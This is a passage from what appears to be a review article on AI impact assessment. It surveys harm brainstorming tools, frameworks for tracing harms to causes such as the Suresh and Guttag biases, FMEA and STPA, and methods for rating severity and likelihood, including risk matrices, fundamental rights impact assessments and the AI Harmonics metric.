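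Most of these tools serve one person at a screen, while real assessments often happen in meetings. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. Six groups discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for allocating donated kidneys. The groups listed benefits, risks and ways to reduce those risks, and outside raters then scored each idea.

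For the chatbot, groups with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, but most of the gain was in benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96, though raters found these risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46, with no clear difference in plausibility or severity. A language model's training data presumably contains much more about companion chatbots than about how a transplant service works. The risks people thought of themselves were more often long-term or social, while the assistant's were mostly about errors the model could make. Each condition had only two or three groups, so these results are suggestive at best.

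People in these workshops wanted to think first and ask the assistant later, when they had run out of ideas or needed help sorting sticky notes. They found an earlier version intrusive because it interrupted with its own suggestions. Thinking first also makes sense because several participants worried that the assistant's ideas would crowd out their own. When time was short, they also became less critical of its output.

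Among the groups that assessed the chatbot, those with the assistant felt less anxious about the product and more comfortable recommending it to a friend than those without, even though the chatbot was the same. This is worrying for anyone who runs such sessions, since a team may feel reassured simply because the assessment went well.

The newest tool, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), addresses the complaint about irrelevant incidents. It ranks 2,034 past incidents by similarity of wording and by whether they share features with a new product, such as the type of technology, the setting, the scale and the kind of user. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, a search by wording alone suggested a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's picture generator. RiskLens suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account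 details. The chatbot service is in a different industry, but a wallet could easily fail in the same way.

The language model GPT-4o compared such pairs of suggestions and chose the one from RiskLens in 212 of 246 cases. GPT-4o had also supplied the scores from which RiskLens learned its ranking, so the result partly reflects how well RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One of the researchers judged 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them (kappa 0.71). That agreement is far higher than among the Farsight raters, but choosing the more relevant of two incidents is much easier than scoring how severe an imagined harm would be.

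Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mostly students and researchers, plan how to assess a product's risks, once before using the tool and once after. The participants rated their own later plans as better on all 11 measures. The study had no comparison group, and people usually think a plan has improved after they spend an hour or two on it. None of the trials described here followed a product to release.

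### A checklist for the whole project

The methods above work best early, when a team has an idea and perhaps a prototype. But some harms enter later, through the training data, the choice of tests or the lack of a way to complain. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole project with a checklist for each of six stages: formulating the problem, assembling the data, designing the model, training it, evaluating it, and monitoring it in use. It also gives common questions, real cases and ways to reduce harm for each stage.

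The playbook's first checklist overlaps with Harms Modeling, since the team writes down intended uses, benefits and risks. It adds several items that Microsoft's steps lack. The team names the people responsible for the ethical side of the project and checks whether earlier attempts to automate the same task made unfairness worse. It also lists specific inappropriate uses and records what is lost in turning a human goal into a task for a machine. For the mathematics tutor, the goal is that a child understands fractions, but the model's task may be to produce a correct explanation, which the child could still fail to understand.

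Smith and colleagues also want teams to ask whether they need AI at all, and whether the model could hurt people even if it works. Their example is a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A more accurate version would be more dangerous, because being gay is illegal in many countries. Testing the model for errors would not reveal this danger, which is best noticed before anyone collects the photographs.

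The playbook leaves the decisions to its readers. It has no scores or threshold for stopping, and Smith and colleagues state that they will not judge what is right or wrong. They spent 16 months on it, reviewed more than 100 sources and consulted 21 experts. This preparation is good evidence that the questions are sensible, but it doesn't show that a busy team will answer them honestly. *AI LEGO* (2025) applies a similar idea to teams in which some members don't build models. It combines a checklist for each stage of development with personas, invented people who stand in for affected groups, so that those members can spot bad design choices early.

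### When nobody knows the use

Harms Modeling starts from a system's purpose, while Farsight starts from a prompt. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to write down, because people can put it to many uses its developer did not choose. The same model may tutor a child and draft an eviction letter. Imagining the uses is hard even for people working on a specific feature. Participants in the Farsight study named it as their most common difficulty, and an engineer in the earlier interviews said that without knowing the uses "it's really hard to envision what harms would be".

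*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three well-known assessment forms. Some teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and others assessed one that interviews job applicants. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. A team assessing the interviewer can start with the applicants the chatbot might reject unfairly, but a team assessing the general-purpose chatbot has to invent a user and a setting first, and every harm it lists depends on that invention.

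A team can generate many possible uses and assess each, as Farsight does. This helps, but the list is never complete, and the uses that catch a company unprepared are likely to be ones that neither its staff nor a language model thought of. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes starting from the system and collecting evidence at three layers, each covering more of the context in which the system is used.

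1. *Capability* covers what the system and its parts do when tested on their own. Evaluators can run fixed sets of questions, attack the model to provoke bad output or inspect the training data.
2. *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use the system. Evaluators can run experiments, or watch people in a hospital or another real setting, and they may need to follow them for months.
3. *Systemic impact* covers the effects on society, the economy and the natural environment once many people use the system. Evaluators can study jobs, trust in the media or water use near data centres, and can make forecasts before release.

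Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate this with misinformation. A capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them takes a study of users, because belief depends on who is reading and whether the application labels its output. No test of the model or of a single user can show whether public trust in shared sources then falls, because that depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions. The layers don't form a sequence, so different people can work on them at the same time.

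This partly solves the problem of not knowing how a model will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model can measure how often it gets fractions wrong, and in which languages, before anyone builds a tutor with it. The company that builds the tutor can then watch children use it, and an education ministry can check whether results diverge between schools that have it and schools that don't. But the framework cannot predict which capabilities will matter. Testers still have to guess that children will ask about fractions in order to test for it, and much of the evidence at the outer layers arrives only after release.

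Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, the innermost layer, while few studied users or wider effects. Three-quarters dealt only with text, four covered audio, and none covered video. Capability tests were more common partly because they can run overnight on a computer, while a study of children needs a school's permission and takes several months.

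Other researchers have since used the layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for language models, uses them to explain why tests of a model alone cannot establish real-world harm. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues used language models to sort nearly 1,900 past incidents involving companies that report to the US securities regulator, according to the layer where the harm arose. They placed 1,107 at the capability layer, 472 at the human interaction layer and 315 at the systemic layer.

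About four in ten of these incidents arose at layers that evaluators rarely examined in 2023. The true share is probably higher, because incident records tend to miss harms that build up slowly. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' warnings to investors. Filings before and after the event failed to mention the relevant kind of risk for 60% of the systemic incidents, compared with 44% of the capability incidents.

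## How is a harm traced to its cause?

A team that finds a harm needs to know its cause, because the same unfair result can arise in different ways, each needing a different fix. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker builds a tool that uses résumés to predict who would make a good lab technician, and it favours men. He adds many more women's résumés, but the tool's behaviour doesn't change.

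Harm taxonomies are little help in tracing a harm to its cause. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, but not which step in building the system went wrong. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that most other taxonomies also leave out how harms arise.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag circulated their framework in 2019 and later expanded it to seven sources of harm. They call each source a "bias" and tie it to a stage in building or using a model.

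| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data is accurate, but the world it records is unfair | Software trained on news and web text links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men | Sample some groups more or less heavily, so that the data does not repeat the pattern |
| Representation bias | Some groups are scarce in the data | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the US, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India | Collect more data on the missing groups |
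| Measurement bias | The team records a poor stand-in for what it cares about | Tools that predict crime learn from arrests, which are more common where there are more police | Choose a better measure, or record it more carefully |
| Aggregation bias | One model treats different groups as if they were alike | A general language tool can mistake a local rapper's lyrics for threats in posts by young people in Chicago | Let the model take group differences into account |
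| Learning bias | The training method sacrifices rare cases | Compressing a model can hurt its accuracy most on under-represented groups | Change the objective or the training method |
| Evaluation bias | The test data does not resemble the people the model will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face datasets, so tests missed how badly products worked for them | Report results by group and build better test sets |
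| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Courts use a tool that predicts reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence | Show users how uncertain the prediction is and help them weigh it against other information |

Suresh and Guttag discuss these repairs but deliberately offer no checklist, because one would suggest that the solutions are complete and work everywhere. The sources of harm also overlap. Learning bias does the most damage to groups that are already scarce in the data, so collecting more data on them can reduce it too. Evaluation bias is unusual because it hides a fault instead of creating one, so a better test set doesn't fix the model that failed, although it encourages developers to improve the next one.

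The framework also has a mathematical form, which helps to explain why a repair works or fails. It treats the whole process as a chain of functions:

- *s* selects the people who end up in the data from everyone the team is interested in.
- *r* and *t* replace the things the team cares about with things it can record. *r* does this for the inputs, such as a person's skills, and *t* for the answer that the model should learn, such as whether the person is good at the job.
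- *f* is the model, which predicts the recorded answer from the recorded inputs.
- *k* scores the model on test data.
- *h* turns the model's output, together with other circumstances, into a decision about someone.

Collecting more data changes only *s*. This can cure representation bias, but it assumes that *r* and *t* are already acceptable.

### Diagnosing a hiring tool

The co-worker's tool learned from people's ratings of applicants. He wanted it to predict who would do the job well, but it learned to predict who would get a good rating. If the raters undervalued women, the fault is in *t*, and new résumés rated by the same people will have the same fault.

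Suppose 80% of the men and 80% of the women could do the job well, but the raters approved 80% of the men and only 60% of the women. The tool would learn an approval rate for women of about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points if it had data on 100 randomly chosen women, or 1 point if it had data on 10,000. The extra data would make the estimate of the raters' approval rate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 80%.

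More data would help if the ratings were fair but few women had applied before. The tool might have too few examples to learn, for instance, that a career break has little to do with laboratory skill.

An ordinary accuracy test may not separate these two situations, because it usually relies on the same ratings. A tool that approves 60% of women agrees very well with raters who did the same. The employer therefore first needs a better measure of quality. It could remove names and other signs of sex from a sample of old résumés and ask several people to rate them again. If the women's ratings rise compared with the men's, the old ratings are at least part of the cause. If they don't, the employer can retrain the tool on growing numbers of women's résumés. If the gap then shrinks, that would point to representation bias.

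If a gap remains after both checks, the employer needs to look for other causes. It can try a different training objective to check for learning bias. It can also test whether the same qualification predicts success differently for men and women, which would suggest aggregation bias, although discrimination law may limit what it can do about that in hiring. It should also compare the tool's rankings with the recruiters' final choices, because recruiters may treat a rough score as a final decision, which is a form of deployment bias that better training data would not prevent.

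Historical bias is the most awkward result. If women have less experience on paper because earlier employers gave them fewer chances, both the ratings and the tool could be accurate. The employer then has to decide whether the job needs that experience, which is not a technical question.

### Asking people to link biases to harms

Suresh and Guttag explain where a fault arises, but not which harms to expect from it. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tried to connect faults to harms by asking people. They chose two domains, disease diagnosis and hiring, and five biases: representation, measurement, algorithmic (roughly what Suresh and Guttag call learning bias), evaluation and deployment. They used GPT-4 to help write 40 short scenarios, each about one bias and one stakeholder, such as a patient, a job applicant, a developer or a company.

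The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them aged 18 to 25 and studying technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and, for each, chose up to two harms from a list based on the Shelby taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. The researchers collected the answers in an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias. Each cell lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular harms if none reached half.

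For each of the five biases, between 47% and 80% of respondents chose damage to health and well-being as a harm to patients. For job applicants, the most common answer was usually lost opportunity, which 58% chose for representation bias and 72% for evaluation bias. Answers varied more between biases when the question was about social groups. For measurement bias in diagnosis, 79% chose stereotyping and 63% chose people losing the chance to define their own identity.

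Tantalaki and colleagues then tested whether the choice of harm varied with the type of bias more than chance would explain. Of the eight combinations of domain and stakeholder they tested, only patient groups gave a clear result (p = 0.001). Four others counted as significant only because the researchers set the threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

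The domain seems to have influenced people's answers more than the bias did. They mostly expected poor health from a faulty diagnostic system and lost opportunities from a faulty hiring tool, whichever bias it had. If they are right, an investigator can rarely work out the cause from the harm alone. But ECHO measures the links that people perceive and does not establish causes. Some students chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. The matrix is more useful early in a project, when a team knows its data is limited and wants to consider who might be harmed.

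### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers have traced accidents in aircraft and power plants for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, starts from parts that can fail. The analyst goes through these steps:

1. List the functions of a system's parts, or the steps of a process.
2. Write down how each could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
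3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify how anyone would notice the failure, and score it from 1 (almost certain to be noticed) to 10 (almost certain to be missed).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

A hiring tool might extract each applicant's work history but skip part-time jobs, which would lower the scores of many parents. An analyst might give this failure 7 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 8 for detection, so its priority number is 7 × 5 × 8 = 280. A crash that stops all applications for a day might get 8, 3 and 1, for a priority number of 24. The crash is more severe, but somebody will notice and repair it at once, while the missing jobs could go unnoticed for years.

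*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a newer method, which the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed. It starts from losses that people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could allow them. For the hiring tool, the analysis could run as follows:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is that a capable applicant misses out on a job. The hazard that leads to it is that the company rejects people without a fair reading.
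2. *Draw the control structure.* This is a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. A manager sets a cut-off score, the tool applies it, and a recruiter reads the résumés that remain. Nothing comes back about the people below the cut-off.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each instruction in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could do harm if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Here the manager might set the cut-off too high, or lower it only after the best applicants have gone elsewhere.
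4. *Write loss scenarios,* which explain why someone might take each unsafe action. The manager may believe that the vendor tested the tool for this job, when the vendor had tested it for another.

This loss can occur even if no part of the tool breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes more generally that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly. FMEA could easily miss such a case because its analysts look for failures one part or step at a time.

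### What happened when researchers tried them on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, described both methods to 30 practitioners at six companies. Most liked the structure, and many valued that STPA begins with stakeholders and what they could lose. But they already found it difficult to connect a risk to the part of the system responsible for it, and one research scientist said it was hard even to get people to write down a model of the whole system. A product manager thought companies would need "an entirely new type of person" to do the work. These were first impressions, after about five minutes of explanation for each method.

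Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried the methods themselves in *Beyond the ML Model*. They analysed text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and use by artists. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who develop or evaluate such models. With FMEA, they found 47 failure modes across the three stages, and with STPA, 47 unsafe control actions, though many of the problems overlapped. Applying one method to one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

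Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the model would work less well for artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed certain coordination problems between teams. For example, ethics staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late to build the filters. An audit of the finished model could detect the harmful pictures but would not reveal that the requirements had arrived late.

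This is good evidence that the methods prompt people to look beyond the model. It is weaker evidence that the methods identify true causes, because Rismani and colleagues were predicting failures and had no record of actual failures to compare with their lists. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and a different diagram of the same system would have produced different results.

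*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) later adapted STPA to AI more fully, applying it to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The resulting guideline, PHASE, covers harms such as lost privacy or creativity as well as injury. Analysts using it also consider that a model's abilities may change after an update while its safeguards stay the same.

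Suppose a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after an alert from the sepsis model. To find the cause, the analyst works backward through the control diagram and asks whether the training data lacked some relevant condition, whether the model learned badly from adequate data, or whether the doctor misunderstood the alert. The model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if doctors trust it too much. The diagram also has to reflect the hospital's rules, because an alert that doctors must obey effectively controls them, even if its makers call it an aid.

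*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models and examines the hazard that a model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns, however, that the more detail analysts include within the boundary they set for the analysis, the more likely people are to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

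### When several causes act together

Real harms often have several causes, though all these methods are easiest to explain with one. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older form of hazard analysis to look for unfairness in people and software together. Three analysts tried the method on an invented hiring process, in which an AI system ranks candidates and a recruiter can overrule it. They found eight hazards, including unbalanced data, recruiters who rely too heavily on the ranking, and stereotyped judgements by people.

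Broccia and colleagues then studied recruitment at a machinery company and a public university or college. They found hazards in up to 27% of the elements in these processes, and staff agreed that the hazards were relevant. This agreement is some evidence, since the staff knew the process well, but the researchers did not show that any of the hazards had caused an unfair rejection.

Joint causes also make it hard to divide the blame. Suppose a hiring tool scores women slightly too low and recruiters read only the 20 highest-ranked résumés. A woman ranked 25th might have got an interview if the scores had been fair, or if the recruiters had read 30 résumés, so it makes little sense to attribute 60% of her rejection to the tool and 40% to the recruiters.

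Testing one repair at a time can mislead a team when either of two causes is enough to produce the harm. If biased ratings and a shortage of data are each enough to push a woman below the cut-off, fixing only one leaves her below it. The team might wrongly conclude that the part it fixed was harmless. To avoid this, it has to test repairs in combination. Two suspected causes require four versions of the system: one with no repairs, one with each repair alone, and one with both. Five suspected causes require 32 versions, which is probably more than most teams will build.

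Even this requires access to the training data, the scores, the cut-off used that day and a log of what the recruiter saw and did. The hypothetical process in the fairness study has a component that keeps such records, but many real processes may not. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon chose their three cases partly because they could work closely with the developers. Companies usually treat faults in their internal processes as confidential, and incident records based on news reports seldom include them.

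*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explores another approach, mapping systems from the registers in which public bodies list the algorithms they use. STPA normally depends on designers, managers and operators who know different parts of the system, and a register entry can replace only some of that knowledge. A rejected applicant usually has even less information. Someone who sends an employer pairs of matching résumés under men's and women's names can show that the process treats women worse, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the old ratings, the model or the recruiter.

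## How is the seriousness of a harm judged?

A thorough search usually finds more harms than a team can deal with at once, so the team has to decide which to tackle first and which are bad enough to stop the product. It usually estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, then combines the two estimates.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The team ranks each harm on both scales, which often run from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, and finds the cell where the ranks meet. In many matrices, that cell contains the product of the two ranks.

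| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The organisation then decides what each score requires. It might accept harms that score up to 3, demand a fix for scores from 4 to 8, and refuse to release a product with any harm that scores 9 or more. Filling in a matrix takes little time, and it gets engineers, lawyers and managers to discuss the same two questions.

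The severity of a harm depends on how badly it affects each person, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. A harm can be severe in one of these respects and minor in another. A chatbot that gives a million people slightly wrong bus times does a small harm that ends the same day. If it persuades one patient to stop taking heart medicine, the harm may be permanent. An assessor who gives each case a single severity rank has to weigh how badly people are harmed against how many are harmed, and readers cannot tell from the rank alone how the assessor did so.

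Frameworks also differ in where they count the number of people affected. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) includes it in likelihood, as "exposure", while other methods include it in severity. A team that carelessly combines two methods could count the same people twice.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives three reasons why some harms are hard to rank. A loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, even though the person now fears what others will do with the information. The same loss can matter more to one person than to another, as when a destroyed heirloom had a low market price but meant a lot to its owner. And one system may affect millions of later decisions, which nobody can trace in full.

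### Why multiplying ranks misleads

The ranks in a matrix are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the distances between ranks. Multiplying them treats severity 4 as exactly twice as bad as severity 2, although the scale establishes only that it is worse.

Suppose a team scores harms by multiplying likelihood by severity. Harm A has likelihood 4 and severity 2, and harm B has likelihood 2 and severity 3. A scores 8 and B scores 6, so the team deals with A first. Then someone relabels the four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 10. B now scores 10 and moves ahead of A, even though the levels are in the same order and nobody has changed their mind about either harm.

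| | Levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 | Levels labelled 1, 2, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Harm B | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

A's likelihood label is twice B's, so B comes first if the third level is more than twice as bad as the second. The original labels make it 1.5 times as bad, and the new ones make it 2.5 times as bad. If the second level means a benefit payment that arrives a week late and the third means eviction, few people would say the third is only 1.5 times as bad. The likelihood labels have the same problem, since "4" might stand for a 90% chance and "2" for a 1% chance.

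If one harm ranks at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on one of them, it comes first whatever positive numbers the team gives the levels, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. For other pairs, the order can depend on how far apart the numbers are, which the team has to decide. The risk priority number in failure mode and effects analysis has the same weakness, with three ranks instead of two.

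Averaging can also hide a serious harm. Suppose an assessment covers four rights and rates the harm to them 1, 1, 1 and 4. The average is 1.75, which looks mild. A system rated 2 for every right would look worse, although it does no grave harm to any of them. The assessors could also lower the first system's average to 1.3, without changing the system, by adding six rights that it barely affects, each rated 1.

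### How likely is what?

The likelihood of a harm depends on which event the team has in mind. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall compare this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, and people have a million conversations with it each year. The chance that any particular conversation does harm is 0.001%, but the chance of at least one harmful conversation during the year is above 99.9%, and the company should expect about ten. It could justifiably rate the harm as very unlikely or almost certain, depending on whether it measures likelihood per conversation or per year.

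The company can also choose how to treat missing data. If it tests 300 conversations and finds no dangerous advice, it can report the observed rate of zero, or it can report about 1%, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever method gives the more convenient answer. They point out that reporting observed rates gives a company a reason to collect little data, because harms it never observes count as zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This seems sensible, because a large gap between the estimates is itself useful information.

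### Expected risk and the severity-first approach

Multiplication works when the numbers measure real quantities. Expected risk is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, added up over all outcomes:

expected risk = P(1) × s(1) + P(2) × s(2) + …

For example, a 30% chance of losing €1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of €300. This calculation is sound because €1,000 really is twice €500.

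Many harms have no such unit. In 2021, the European Commission assessed the likely effects of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and concluded that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes put a price on such effects. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum settles one person's claim and is a poor measure of what privacy is worth to everyone else.

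Expected risk can also make a rare catastrophe look minor. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both have an expected toll of 0.001 deaths. Many people would want stronger safeguards against the first.

In a severity-first approach, the assessor grades the severity of each harm, sets a threshold, and only then estimates the likelihood of the harms above it. This saves effort, because measuring probabilities takes a lot of work, and it prevents anyone from dismissing a catastrophe as too unlikely before considering how bad it would be. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly takes this approach. The Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how likely each use is to harm a passer-by.

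Severity thresholds can miss harms that build up over time. One social media post may affect a user's mood only slightly, and so fall below almost any threshold, even if thousands of such posts could make the user ill. A team can avoid this by grading the total effect on a person over a year as well as the effect of each use.

### Rating each right separately

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how a system may affect people's legal rights, one right at a time. The AI Act requires some deployers to carry one out. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on a questionnaire to help these deployers.

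In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, presents a method for researchers who apply for EU funding. Mantelero describes the method as consistent with the AI Act but says it is not official EU guidance, so a company that follows it cannot be sure it has met its legal duties.

Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes how the grading works. The researchers first identify the rights that a project could affect, with help from an annex of examples covering 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They then make two judgements about each right, using the levels low, medium, high and very high:

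- *Likelihood* depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach.
- *Severity* depends on how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right.

Together these give one level for that right. The method doesn't turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights.

Mantelero's note mentions companion robots for schoolchildren, which could affect their education, their freedom of thought and respect for cultural differences. If a research team planned to test such a robot in 12 schools, the team's ratings might look like this.

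| Right | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | The robot stores everything that pupils say | High | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | It often misunderstands children with a speech disorder | Medium | High |
| Freedom of thought and religion | It presents one faith as normal and others as odd | Low | High |
| Education | Pupils lose lesson time when it breaks down | Medium | Low |

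Deleting each recording after an hour can lower the first rating, but it does not change the other three. Better privacy protection does not help a child whom the robot cannot understand. In the 2024 article, Mantelero uses the example of credit scoring to argue that a low risk to one right cannot compensate for a high risk to another. Mantelero also criticises the scoring in Canada's government assessment tool and in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method.

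Even when the matrix uses words instead of numbers, someone has to decide whether low likelihood and high severity together make a medium or a high risk, and that decision gives more weight to one or the other. The advantage of using words is that a team can write the rule down in advance and defend it. When a team multiplies scores, the weighting depends on the numbers assigned to each level, and people may not notice that choosing those numbers was a decision about risk.

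Mantelero also argues that existing data protection assessments are a poor substitute, because in practice organisations give little attention to other rights when making them. The note is somewhat dated. As Rijo reports, its web sources date from the first half of 2024, and it omits the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) developed a closely related method, a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) model, under Mantelero's leadership and tested it within a network of data protection officers. The guide to the model is also available in Croatian as *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), and its authors include people from a bank, a town council and three universities. Its four worked cases give some reason to think that organisations can complete the assessment, but they do not establish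 that a second team would choose the same levels.

A team can also fill in every level without thinking much about any of them. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist is strong and dangerous.

### AI Harmonics: ranking harms from incident data

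A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) grades one system before it is used. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks whole categories of harm, using records of past incidents. Its method is designed to need only an order of severity, because people may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss without agreeing on how much worse.

Vei and colleagues analysed 816 annotations that experts made between 14 March and 11 April 2024, using the collaborative taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues. Each annotation links an incident to a category of harm and a group of people affected. The researchers ranked nine such groups by severity, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. For each category of harm, they then calculated the share of annotations linked to each group.

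Their measure, called AIH, is the area under a curve built from these shares. They adapted it from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, but for ranked groups it reduces to a short formula:

AIH = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Each group counts toward the average as often as it appears in the annotations. With nine groups, a category scores 0.06 if all its annotations concern the lowest group and 0.94 if they all concern the highest. The table gives the results for the chosen order, then the lowest and highest scores that any order of the nine groups could produce.

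| Category of harm | AIH | Range over all possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
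| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. To test their ranking of categories, they randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.97 or more). The top and bottom categories also stayed much the same after they deleted up to 80% of the annotations.

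These tests are less reassuring than they look, because swapping neighbours changes the order only slightly, while people may disagree completely about whose harm matters most. Reversing the order would lower the score for political and economic harms from 0.85 to 0.15 and move financial harms from last place to first. The score of 0.85 is almost the highest that any order could give, largely because the chosen order puts the public and governments at the top.

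The order also ranks harms by who suffers them, regardless of how severe they are. An artist's death would count for less than a nuisance to the general public, and harm to vulnerable groups would count for less than harm to a government. Vei and colleagues stress that their order is only an illustration and that users can supply their own. The results are therefore also only illustrative, and a government should not use them to put political harms ahead of physical ones.

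The measure still has part of the problem with ranks, because an average rank treats every step between groups as equal. For example, if one category's annotations fall half on the lowest group and half on the highest, its average rank is 5, so it scores lower than a category whose annotations all fall on the sixth group. But if harm to the highest group were 20 times as serious as harm to the lowest, and the sixth group's value stayed at 6, the first category would average 10.5 and score higher.

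The data can also count an incident more than once, because several experts could annotate it. The dates and taxonomy match the tests that Abercrombie and colleagues ran on 39 incidents, so the 816 annotations probably cover no more than a few dozen events. AIH also ignores how common a category is. Human rights harms to vulnerable groups and to users were the most frequent combinations in the data, with 40 and 39 annotations, but human rights ranked only sixth. The method is better for showing how priorities change when people disagree about severity than for deciding what the priorities should be.

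### Scores or rights?

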